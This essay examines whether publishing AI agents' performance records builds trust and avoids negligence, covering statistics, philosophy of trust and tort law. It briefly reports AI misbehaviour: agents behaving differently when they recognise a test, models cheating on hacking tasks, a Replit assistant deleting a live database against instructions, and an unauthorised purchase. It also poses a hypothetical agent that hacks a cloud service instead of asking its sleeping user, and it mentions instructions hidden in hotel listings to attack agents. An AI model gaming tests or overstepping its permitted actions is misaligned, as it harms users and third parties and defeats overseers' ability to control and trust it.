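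Attackers pose a different problem because they choose the conditions. A criminal can hide instructions in a hotel listing, try different wordings until one works, and then use that wording on every customer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Three thousand bookings made before anyone attacked the agent are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under attack. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave attacks out of their reliability metrics, so a good score on them isn't evidence that an agent is secure.

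Finally, an average can hide the largest risk, because most of the expected loss could come from an event that has never happened in the record. Suppose that the booking agent chose the wrong seat in 60 of its 3,000 bookings and each mistake cost $20 to fix, an average of 40 cents per booking. If the chance of an unauthorised $6,000 purchase were at the upper bound of 0.1%, it would add an expected $6 per booking, or 15 times as much. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would add 60 cents, which is still more than the seat mistakes.

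Pan and colleagues say that most failures of AI agents are benign but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. They also cite the aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets that target would take three billion flight hours without such an error, which is more than any manufacturer could fly before selling its first aircraft.

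### An agent fitted to one user

A proxy agent has hardly any record of its own. After a year of 200 bookings without an error, an agent fitted to the office manager would have an upper bound of 1.5% on its error rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 15 years without an error, and part of the count would have to restart each time the developer adjusted the agent to the manager's changing preferences.

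Other customers' bookings can supply some of the missing evidence. If all the fitted agents use the same payment software, which asks for confirmation before buying anything, their combined record is good evidence about unauthorised purchases. It is much weaker evidence about whether the manager's agent leaves enough time to change planes, because the fitting alters decisions of that kind.

### Selective reporting and behaviour under test

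An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 bookings without a failure. If 20 companies each sell an agent like that, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them gets such a clean run, and that company has the best reason to publish. A single developer can get the same effect by choosing which version, month or list of tasks to report. The rule of three would no longer apply to a record selected this way, even though the 3,000 clean bookings were genuine.

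Staufer and colleagues found gaps in developers' safety disclosures, so developers could be leaving out unfavorable results. Some may instead have measured nothing, but customers still can't treat the published results as a fair sample.

The choice of tasks can change a score even when nobody intends to mislead. One of the benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used contains 50 airline tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the agents' accuracy rose significantly.

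Agents may also behave differently in tests than in actual use. The simulated customers in the Li study cooperate and never change their objective, as real customers sometimes do. Small changes to a test can also affect the results. In Kouremetis's audit of hacking tasks, models cheated far less under stricter instructions. An agent that recognised a test might behave better in it than it does with customers. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error, but the figure would still be misleading.

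Rabanser and colleagues mention two failures by agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. One was Operator's purchase. In the other, an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Two incidents can't establish how often such failures happen or why, but they give customers a reason to prefer figures from real bookings, like the invented agent's 3,000, to figures from simulations.

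### Making the figures more useful

Developers can deal with several of these problems by publishing the number of attempts alongside the number of failures. Pan and colleagues show the difference this makes for self-driving cars. Four companies testing in California reported that their cars left autonomous mode 479 times between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Pan and colleagues also used the mileage to check whether the events were clumped. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly when they treated the events as independent, but after allowing for clumping they could not distinguish the fall from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement.

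An outside auditor can check whether the developer would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that any claim of "zero events" should prompt them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part and for how long. The first question is pressing for agents because Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally, after the agent had made changes that the system accepted. An auditor could plant 100 fake unauthorised purchases in the booking agent's payment data and see how many the developer catches. If the developer catches only 50, the upper bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

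Reporting by task and severity helps the school-trip organiser and anyone worried about a $6,000 loss, but each category contains fewer bookings and so has a looser bound. The remedy is to pool records across versions and state the assumption behind the pooling. Suppose the booking agent's previous version made 27,000 clean bookings. If the update changed nothing that affects purchases, the combined 30,000 bookings lower the bound to 0.01%. A reader who counts each old booking as only a tenth of a new one would have 5,700 bookings (3,000 + 2,700) and a bound of about 0.05%. A reader who gives the old version no weight would have only the 3,000 new bookings and a bound of 0.1%.

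Winkler and colleagues work through a medical case of this kind. Doctors know that an old contrast agent, a substance given before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three alone gives an upper bound of 1.8%. If the doctors start from the old agent's rate and are 95% sure that the new one is no more than five times as risky, the upper bound falls to 0.11% and the best estimate is 0.022%.

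That estimate is about a seventh of the old agent's rate, but 167 patients are weak evidence for so large a drop. The old agent would have caused no reactions in about 78% of groups that size. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the starting assumption. A developer that pools its records this way should therefore publish the count for each version separately and let readers decide how much weight to give each.

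## Trust and whether publication builds it

A traveller who has read an AI agent's careful performance record still has to decide whether to give it a payment card. According to the 2024 proposal, publication should help with this decision because it "builds trust". Whether it does depends partly on what trust is, since a record supports some kinds of dependence much better than others.

### Kant's walks and the scheduling app

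Clatterbuck and colleagues begin with a story about Immanuel Kant, who supposedly took his walks so punctually that people in Königsberg could set their clocks by him. Suppose a neighbour does this without telling him, and is late for a meeting when Kant changes his routine one day. The neighbour may be disappointed but can't reasonably feel betrayed, because Kant never promised anyone a regular walk. If a scheduling app malfunctions and makes the neighbour late, the neighbour can more reasonably feel betrayed by the company that runs it.

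The neighbour relies on Kant, which means only that the neighbour depends on him. Trust, as the three authors use the word, also includes the expectation that the other party knows about the dependence and will treat it as a reason to do what is needed. Trustworthiness is whatever makes that expectation correct. People can place great trust in a con artist who isn't trustworthy, and they may not yet trust an excellent new agent that is.

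The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "Reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust," but notes that some philosophers disagree. Researchers who study how people use machines distinguish the two differently. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), they define trust as an attitude toward an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about what to do. By that definition, a neighbour who feels sure of Kant's punctuality does trust him. Experiments on AI almost always measure trust in this weaker sense, by asking people how confident they are or counting how often they follow the machine's advice.

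### Jones's three conditions

The account of trustworthiness used here comes from the philosopher Karen Jones. In her draft *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she argues that nobody is trustworthy in general. A person is trustworthy to somebody, in some domain, if she is competent in that domain and would treat the other person's counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A stronger reason can still outweigh it, so a friend who fails to drive someone to the airport because her child is in hospital has not shown herself untrustworthy.

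Jones calls this basic trustworthiness. Rich trustworthiness also requires a person to signal reliably what others can count on her for. She must know the limits of her competence, or she will promise too much or hide abilities that others could have used. Clatterbuck and colleagues turn this into three conditions: competence, motivation, and evidence of both.

The idea of competence applies fairly easily to AI agents, provided it also takes account of each user's preferences. An agent that gets its user to the airport an hour before departure may be competent for Matt, who accepts that risk, but not for Pat, who wants three hours. Motivation is harder to apply because it is unclear whether an AI agent has any. The paper proposes considering the "AI-human partnership", which includes the people and procedures that oversee the agent, rather than the agent alone. People already trust institutions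 in a similar way. A customer can trust a bank teller she has never met if the bank hires, trains and checks its tellers so that they will act as customers expect.

For the third condition, the authors recommend publishing performance records, which they call an obvious way to show users that they can depend on an agent.

Moving from the agent to the partnership seems right, but it leaves open whom the partnership serves. Jones points out that different people can count on the same person for incompatible things. A hotel chain that pays a travel company commission might count on it for guests, while the traveller counts on it for the best price. The percentage of missed flights would not show whose interests the company usually puts first.

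### From records to trust

The authors never set out the promise about trust as a formal argument, but their reasoning amounts to this:

1. People need evidence of an agent's competence before they will trust it.
2. A performance record is evidence of competence.
3. Users will see the record and believe it.
4. So publishing the record builds trust.

People often trust an AI agent without first seeing evidence that it is reliable. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about videos, some with help from an AI assistant designed to give wrong answers. Participants typically accepted these answers, and their accuracy fell considerably. They could have checked, but they answered roughly 30% of questions about short videos and 40% about long ones without watching the relevant segment. The claim that people need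 evidence before they trust an agent is more plausible as a claim about when they *should* trust one.

Competence also isn't enough for trust in Jones's sense. Kant's walks had an almost perfect performance record, which justified setting a clock by them, but gave his neighbour no reason to think that Kant would take the neighbour's meetings into account. Similarly, a record of 3,000 clean bookings gives customers good grounds for relying on an agent, but little evidence of what its developer would do if treating customers well became expensive.

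Jones illustrates the difference with an episode from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A merchant, Trifonov, and an army officer make money together from army funds as long as the officer holds his post. When the posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. His record until then was spotless because his own interest happened to coincide with the officer's. A developer may likewise look after customers while competing for them and stop once they find it hard to leave.

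The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats competence and willingness as clear conditions of trustworthiness, but describes a continuing controversy over whether the trustworthy person must also have the right motive. For a routine booking, such as a ticket to New York, a user might reasonably say that reliance is all she needs. Motives matter more when she gives the agent access to her bank account for years, because she then depends on decisions that the developer has not yet made.

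The expectation that users will believe the record runs into the problem that its publisher profits from a good result. Selective reporting can also be a form of manipulation. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, defends an "indifference view" of manipulation, on which the manipulator doesn't care whether an influence gives people good reasons, as long as it works. On this view a developer could manipulate customers with true numbers, by picking whichever ones sell the most subscriptions. A sensible reader will therefore discount figures that nobody else has checked. (Whether users look at records in the first place is a separate question, and the experience with surgeons and investment funds bears on it.)

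Finally, the conclusion follows only if the record is good. Publishing an 8% failure rate ought to make people trust an agent less.

### O'Neill and Nguyen against transparency

Some philosophers think that publication can damage trust even when the results are good. Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that people reported less trust in British institutions while those institutions were publishing more about themselves. She suggested that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth", that readers with more information than they can sort or check may end up more uncertain, and that published targets change behaviour. For example, a school can improve its results by choosing an easier exam board, and a hospital can shorten its waiting list by concentrating on the procedures that reduce it fastest, regardless of medical priority. O'Neill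 argues that deception, rather than secrecy, undermines trust, and that transparency reduces secrecy without necessarily reducing deception.

The historical part of this case is weak, partly for reasons O'Neill gives herself. She doubts that trust declined, because people who told pollsters they distrusted water companies and hospitals kept drinking the water and wanting the operations. If the polls don't establish a loss of trust, they can't show that transparency caused one. Her explanations are stronger, because each describes something that could happen to a performance record.

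Her remedy is also compatible with publishing. She wants people to have information they can trace to a source and check, and institutions to answer to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. A developer could satisfy much of this by letting an outsider compare its failure counts with its refund claims.

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen accepts O'Neill's worry that experts will act as before and invent reasons for the public, but argues that the demand for transparency also changes what experts do. Experts often act for reasons that outsiders can't assess, such as a paediatrician's sense that a baby looks ill. If they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they come under pressure to do only what outsiders can understand. In the worst case, they adopt the public measure as their own goal.

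One of his examples is Charity Navigator, which for much of its history rated American charities mainly on how little they spent on administration. Charities competing for good ratings cut so many staff that their work suffered. Another is a US State Department report that judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and so would be rated worse.

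Developers of AI agents could optimize for a published measure more than any charity could, because they can train the product on it directly. An agent could make sure very few customers miss flights by sending them all to the airport five hours early. The proposal's figure for time spent at the airport would reveal this. But the agent could still improve every published figure by declining difficult trips, unless the record also includes the requests it declined.

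Nguyen himself offers a good reply, which is that some activities have what he calls a litmus test, an outcome that non-experts can recognise as a success. Anyone can see that a bridge has stayed up or that a ticket has the wrong date, without understanding engineering or machine learning. So for simple bookings, a developer can publish results without having to simplify or disguise its reasons. Such a test is much harder to find for an agent that writes condolence letters or manages a pension for 30 years.

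Nguyen also warns that people may reshape an activity to fit an easy test, as when "getting healthy" turns into losing weight. A holiday planner judged only on delays and cost might never suggest the slow train along the coast. Still, he regards transparency as necessary "rough medicine", best suited to cases where the stakes are high and the people being scrutinised are likely to be corrupt or biased. A company reporting on its own product fits that description better than a small arts charity does, so his argument is a stronger objection to badly chosen measures than to publishing.

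### Experiments on accuracy and trust

Early experiments tested whether people respond to a machine's performance. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts and mistakes were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments that varied a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants then observed. They measured trust by how often participants changed their own predictions to match the model's, and by asking them how much they trusted it. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what people observed. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*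 (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also examined the model's confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than confidence on whether people followed the model, especially once they had seen how it performed.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a similar pattern for classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. It measured trust by how far people moved toward the classifier's answer and away from the truth. People never trusted a less accurate classifier more than a more accurate one, and accuracy affected trust more than the faithfulness of the accompanying explanations did.

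These results are encouraging for anyone who wants trust to follow performance, but customers will rarely use a reliable agent often enough to judge its reliability for themselves. Suppose a traveller books six trips a year through an agent that botches 5% of bookings. She has about a 74% chance of a year without a problem (0.95⁶), and may then conclude from her own experience that the agent is reliable. If the agent botches only 0.5%, about 3% of such travellers will still have at least one botched booking in a year, and they may abandon the agent, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. A published record covering thousands of trips is better evidence than six of one's own, but the experiments suggest that people may give it less weight than it deserves.

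Accuracy statements have also had disappointing effects in some studies. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to spot deceptive text with a model's help. Telling them the model was about 87% accurate produced roughly the same trust as showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. A heatmap of random words also raised trust significantly. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a follow-up on the same kind of task, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement didn't significantly increase trust. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tried to clarify accuracy figures by comparing them with familiar things. People understood the figures better but did not necessarily rely on the system more sensibly or get better results.

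*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine search queries and rated them on five seven-point scales, such as whether the answer seemed accurate and complete. Some were told that AI had generated the answer, while others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. On average, the AI label reduced trust. However, the label disclosed only that AI was used. A performance record would show how well the AI performs, and could easily increase trust instead.

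Other parts of the experiment tested information closer to a performance record. When the researchers added reference links, trust rose by the same amount whether the links were valid or broken. When they coloured the text to show how confident the AI was, trust fell even where the confidence was high. They also told some participants what percentage of users had found an answer helpful. A high figure (between 65% and 95%) increased trust and a low one (between 5% and 35%) reduced it.

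That percentage resembles a one-line performance record, but the researchers drew it at random. People responded to it in the sensible direction, so a true figure might have helped them. A false figure would have influenced them just as much, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer check the numbers. The effects also extended to behavior, since people who trusted AI search more spent less time evaluating its results.

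Showing an AI's reasoning can raise trust without improving judgement. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with an AI's advice, with or without seeing its reasoning. In one phase they also had a relevant fact, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement when people had no extra fact | Agreement when people had the extra fact |
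|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% |

The extensive version raised agreement by 2.0 percentage points in the ordinary case and by 4.4 points when participants had a specific reason to think for themselves. Both increases are small, but the larger one came in the case where increased agreement was less desirable.

Statements of uncertainty have mixed effects. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that information about accuracy can increase reliance on AI and conveying uncertainty can reduce it. General disclaimers may do less. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated their trust in AI advice at an average of 3.94 out of 5 across 378 ratings, and generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer it carried.

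None of these experiments gave people a record of an agent's completed tasks and then asked them to hand over a task of their own. Their results suggest that published figures would probably change trust, particularly among people with no experience of the agent, but give much less reason to expect that the change would match the agent's quality.

### More trust or better-placed trust

Suppose two agents book trips. The good one botches 0.5% of bookings and the poor one 8%. Using either saves the traveller $10 worth of time, and a botched booking costs $400. An average booking with the good agent is therefore worth $8 to the traveller ($10 − $2), while one with the poor agent loses $22 ($10 − $32). Without records, 60 of every 100 travellers are willing to use either agent. Once both developers publish, 80 use the good agent and 20 still use the poor one:

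| | No record | Record published |
|---|---|---|
| Good agent | 60 users gain $480 | 80 users gain $640 |
| Poor agent | 60 users lose $1,320 | 20 users lose $440 |

Publication reduces the total number of users from 120 to 100, so by that measure trust falls. But the travellers go from a combined loss of $840 to a combined gain of $200. Most of the improvement comes from people who stopped trusting the poor agent.

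The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why publication is better judged by whether it produces calibrated trust than by whether it builds trust. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) adds that trust should also fit the user's goals. A failure rate that is tolerable for a weekend away may be too high for a job interview.

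Clatterbuck and colleagues partly agree. They say that users whose trust is misplaced are deluded, and that developers have moral reasons not to delude them. But they also stress that developers need trust to get customers, whose use helps improve the product. A developer that cares only about getting more trust has an incentive to publish the record of a good agent and withhold that of a poor one.

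The good agent also loses out when its developer doesn't publish its performance record. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* argues that when people can't tell who is trustworthy, those who need help have to guess or manage alone, and the trustworthy don't get the credit and business they have earned. In the example, 20 in every 100 travellers miss out on the good agent until its developer publishes the record.

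If good developers always published their results, customers could treat missing results as a bad sign. But at the end of 2025, most agents in the AI Agent Index had no published internal safety results, so missing results didn't distinguish the poor agents from the good ones.

### Feedback, audits, critics and indemnities

Besides publishing records, the three authors suggest that an agent could earn trust by contacting its user after a bad result. It might explain that the outcome "had a 20% chance of happening" and ask whether the user still wants it to take such risks. The authors think the answers would reveal more about people's attitudes to risk than ordinary ratings do. But users asked just after a bad result, such as a missed flight, may sound more cautious than they will feel a week later.

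If the agent states the risk before each decision, the user can eventually check whether it is accurate, a use of the message that the paper doesn't discuss. Someone who accepts a 20% risk of delay on each of 20 trips should expect about four delays. If the stated risk is right, she would have nine or more only about 1% of the time, so that many delays would give her good reason to doubt the developer's figures. O'Neill recommends this kind of checking, although here it takes 20 trips.

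Asking for feedback doesn't reliably increase trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people worked with an image-detection system, and some of them corrected its errors. Those who gave corrections trusted it significantly less, whether its accuracy then rose, fell or stayed the same. Giving corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) indicates that the effect depends on the kind of task. Lower trust may be an improvement if correcting a system makes people notice errors it was already making.

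The authors also want developers to commit to outside audits, which would answer the worry that developers' own figures are self-interested. Jones likewise says that certification boards and watchdogs can signal competence when they work properly. Nguyen rightly cautions that the public must then decide whether to trust the expert auditor. But judging one auditor may be easier than judging every developer, and an auditor with no stake in sales has less reason to overstate the results.

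Protecting internal critics can bring out information that failure rates don't contain. The paper proposes formal protection from dismissal for employees who act on the company's public commitments. In its account of Uber's fatal crash in 2018, people working on the self-driving system reportedly warned that it was not ready for the road, and the company largely ignored them. Those warnings were evidence about Uber's motives, in particular how it weighed speed against safety, which a performance record leaves out.

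An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, gives users a different kind of evidence. The authors praise Google for promising to protect users of its Duet AI tool against copyright claims: "we will assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved". Adobe, Microsoft and IBM have made similar promises. The authors value these promises mainly because users are less afraid of unknown legal risks when they know what a developer will take responsibility for.

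Such a promise can also signal quality, because it costs more to keep if the product is bad. If the developers of the two booking agents promised to pay $400 for every botched trip, the good agent's developer would pay an average of $2 per booking and the poor agent's developer $32. A company that knew its agent was poor could hardly afford to make the offer. A customer could therefore take the offer as a sign that the agent is good, without understanding failure rates or even believing the published one.

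The indemnity also gives the developer a financial reason to prevent failures, but Jones would not count that as trustworthiness, because the reason disappears when the promise expires. The indemnity is evidence only about the losses it covers. Google's promise concerned copyright, so it would not reassure a traveller whose agent had booked the wrong flight.

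## Negligence and what reasonable care requires of a developer

If no indemnity covers a customer's loss, she may have to sue to recover it. Unless a contract gives her a better claim, she will probably allege negligence, meaning that the developer harmed her by failing to take reasonable care. The 2024 proposal is only partly right that publishing a performance record "avoids problems of negligence", because courts consider what a developer did about a risk as well as what it knew and disclosed.

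### What a claimant has to show

Suppose a traveller tells her booking agent that she has a severe nut allergy. The airline cancels her flight, and the agent books another one but doesn't mention the allergy. She eats the meal on board and spends two days in hospital. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) lists four things a claimant like her has to establish: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, damage, and a causal link between the breach and the damage.

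A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Clatterbuck and colleagues trace it to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 British case in which a woman said she fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a snail in it. American lawyers more often start with *MacPherson v. Buick*, decided by New York's highest court in 1916. A wheel on MacPherson's car had collapsed, and Buick argued that it owed him no duty because he had bought the car from a dealer. The court disagreed, because Buick could have found the defect by a reasonable inspection, even though another company had made the wheel. The developer of a booking agent is in a similar position to Buick when a traveller uses the agent through a travel company.

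A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. The traveller has a good argument for breach if nobody tested whether special requests are carried over to a new booking. Her illness alone doesn't prove a breach, because a carefully built agent will still make some mistakes, just as some of a careful doctor's patients will die.

She also has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. If the airline serves everyone the same meal whatever they request, better software would not have helped her. Finally, she must have suffered actual damage, such as hospital bills and lost earnings. If she had spotted the nuts and eaten nothing, she would have no negligence claim, even if the developer had been careless.

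### Negligence and recklessness

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish negligence from recklessness by what the person knows. A driver who has never had her brakes checked is negligent, but if she knows they are bad and drives anyway, she is reckless.

In tort law, the branch of law that includes negligence, a developer that knows about a risk can still be negligent rather than reckless, for example if it honestly but unreasonably decides that the risk is too small to bother with. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and must omit a precaution so easy, compared with the danger, that omitting it shows indifference.

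| What the developer did | Term in the 2024 paper | Term in tort law |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested, so never learned of the risk | Negligent | Negligent, if a reasonable developer would have tested |
| Found the risk and took adequate precautions | Neither | Neither |
| Found the risk and left out a worthwhile precaution | Reckless | Negligent |
| Found a grave risk and left out a trivially easy precaution | Reckless | Reckless |

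If a developer's tests reveal a serious danger and it releases the agent unchanged, it may be reckless rather than just negligent. Courts in many American states can award punitive damages for recklessness, on top of compensation. Skipping the tests isn't safer, since a developer can be negligent for failing to discover what a reasonable test would have shown.

According to the paper, a developer that has the record must still decide how much risk is unacceptable, which depends on the effort needed to reduce the risk, the size of the possible harm and whether the developer could make up for it afterwards. The paper compares this with speeding, where driving 30 miles per hour over the limit is reckless but 15 over is a borderline case.

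### The argument that testing and publishing are enough

The promise about negligence is easier to assess as an explicit argument:

1. A developer is negligent only if it exposes people to a risk that it doesn't know about but should.
2. Extensive testing tells the developer what its agent's risks are.
3. Publishing the results tells users as well.
4. So a developer that tests its agent and publishes the results isn't negligent.

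The claim that only ignorance makes a developer negligent fits the paper's definition of negligence but is false in tort law. Even under that definition, a developer cleared of negligence by this argument could still be accused of recklessness.

Testing mainly reveals risks that somebody thought to test for. A developer that checks dates and fares in thousands of simulated bookings could still miss that the agent loses allergy notes. Publishing a performance record informs only the people who see it. A stranger who receives an abusive e-mail from somebody's agent has probably never heard of the agent or seen its failure rate.

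The larger gap is that the argument doesn't require the developer to fix anything. Clatterbuck and colleagues avoid this mistake in the paper as a whole, since they also want developers to limit the risks that agents take. Their phrase about negligence is best read as claiming that testing and publishing avoid one kind of carelessness.

### The Hand formula

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge unattended in New York harbour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* he compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

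B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the expected loss that it prevents. Suppose each booking has a 0.1% risk of an error that costs the customer $500. The developer could add a step in which the agent shows the customer the details and waits for confirmation before paying. The step costs $0.05 per booking and halves the risk:

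Expected loss without the step: 0.001 × $500 = $0.50

Expected loss with the step: 0.0005 × $500 = $0.25

The step saves $0.25 for $0.05, so omitting it is careless. Over 40,000 bookings it would cost $2,000 and prevent 20 losses worth $10,000.

Publishing the 0.1% figure changes these numbers only if customers act on it. If it prompts one customer in five to check every booking, and those customers catch half of the errors, the expected loss falls from $0.50 to $0.45. If the confirmation step halves the remaining loss, it still saves more than $0.22 and costs $0.05. The developer is therefore careless if it leaves the step out, even though it told everyone about the risk.

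A fuller calculation would include the customer's time. If confirming takes 30 seconds and she values her time at $20 an hour, each confirmation costs her about $0.17, which brings the total to $0.22, still just below the $0.25 saved. If it takes a minute, the total rises to about $0.38, and the developer could reasonably leave the step out of ordinary bookings. The developer should then consider asking for confirmation only on the most unusual tenth of bookings. If those account for 80% of the expected loss, the step costs less than $0.04 and saves $0.20 per booking, averaged over all bookings.

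Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a similar tension between caution and its drawbacks, using an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak. A woman who drives a carpool finds that the seatbelts in the back don't work. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to arrive late because she was repairing them. The example suggests that people who choose for others should err on the side of safety. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution also harms people, such as an investor whose adviser avoids every promising risk. Similarly, an agent that waits for confirmation may lose a cheap fare, and the developer should count that loss as a drawback of requiring confirmation.

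A performance record supplies the probability and size of the loss. The confirmation step costs $0.05, so it pays for itself whenever the risk is above 1 in 5,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 15,000 bookings without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its agent's risk was below that level. Courts rarely calculate this exactly, and the *Restatement* treats likelihood, severity and burden as the main factors in a broader judgement. But a developer that has measured its agent's failures can make that judgement much better than one that hasn't.

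### When publication counts as care

According to Herbosch, developers' two main duties to users are to develop reliable software and to give adequate instructions for using it reliably. Publishing an agent's performance record can help a developer meet the duty to instruct and warn. Under section 2(c) of the *Restatement*'s volume on products liability, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe.

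A good record is a better warning than a statement that the agent may behave unexpectedly. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, reports the views of more than 20 lawyers and other specialists. They pointed out that a general-purpose agent has so many uses that its developer may not know which dangers to mention. A record broken down by task would at least show which tasks the agent has failed at most often. The traveller could see that the agent often loses special requests after a cancellation.

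The warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. A traveller who knows only the travel company's app is unlikely to see a table on the developer's website. Too many warnings can also be harmful. Herbosch describes "alert fatigue", in which people who see constant warnings begin to ignore the important ones.

If users do act on a record, publishing it is a precaution, so the Hand formula applies to it too. Suppose the record costs $20,000 a year to compile for an agent that makes a million bookings a year, or $0.02 per booking. If it leads customers to avoid a tenth of the $0.50 expected loss per booking, it saves $0.05, which is more than it costs. Keeping the figures private would then be negligent under the formula, a stronger conclusion than the 2024 paper draws.

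Publication could also help to set an industry standard. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that a level of care that seems reasonable now may look negligent once standards are more settled. If most developers published failure rates, an injured customer could cite that practice when suing one that didn't.

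The absence of a standard is a weaker excuse than developers might hope. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them about. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but Hand, the judge in the later barge case, wrote that a whole industry could fall short of reasonable care. Similarly, most agents in the AI Agent Index had no published safety results, but that doesn't show that not publishing them is reasonable.

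### Why a warning doesn't replace a safer design

American product law treats design separately from warnings. Under section 2(b) of the same *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. A developer that warns about a fault can therefore still be liable for not using a safer design.

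*Remove Child Before Washing* quotes the rule in comment l, an official comment on the section, that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." A developer that can reasonably remove a risk by design must do so when a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. If no such design is available, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

The Institute's previous *Restatement* was more favourable to manufacturers. Under its comment j, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product was not defective if it was safe when the warning was followed. The two comments conflict, and not all states follow the newer one.

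FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man saw a prominent warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing somebody into the air, but mounted it anyway. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design that its competitors already used, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict in his favour.

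The injured traveller could argue along the same lines. Disclosing in a performance record that the agent loses one allergy note in 2,000 leaves nearly all of the danger in place, because passengers won't remember the warning during a hurried rebooking. Copying the note automatically to every new reservation would remove most of that danger. She would normally have to identify a specific alternative like this and show that it would have prevented or reduced her injury. Herbosch notes that the alternative need not involve AI, so an ordinary booking form with an allergy box might qualify.

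She would also have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. Courts have sometimes treated informational software as a service rather than a product, but Herbosch expects them to count AI agents as products. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers and charges for the results has a better argument that it sells a service.

### Foreseeing what an agent will do

Agents sometimes cause harms that nobody predicted, and a defendant may argue that it could not have guarded against them. IMDA's group considered a hypothetical user called Alice, who tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The cloud service that holds her card details is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive, but she is asleep, so it hacks into the service. This exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers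 lose money to identity thieves.

Most courts in the English legal tradition require the type of harm to have been foreseeable, but not exactly how it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and suffered burns in the resulting explosion. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even if the explosion wasn't.

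IMDA's group disagreed about how far this reasoning helps Alice's victims. Financial loss from a misbehaving assistant is foreseeable, but some members considered hacking an abnormal escalation from restaurant bookings. Others replied that developers know agents are unpredictable and accept the risk when they release them. That reply is too broad, since it would make every possible harm foreseeable.

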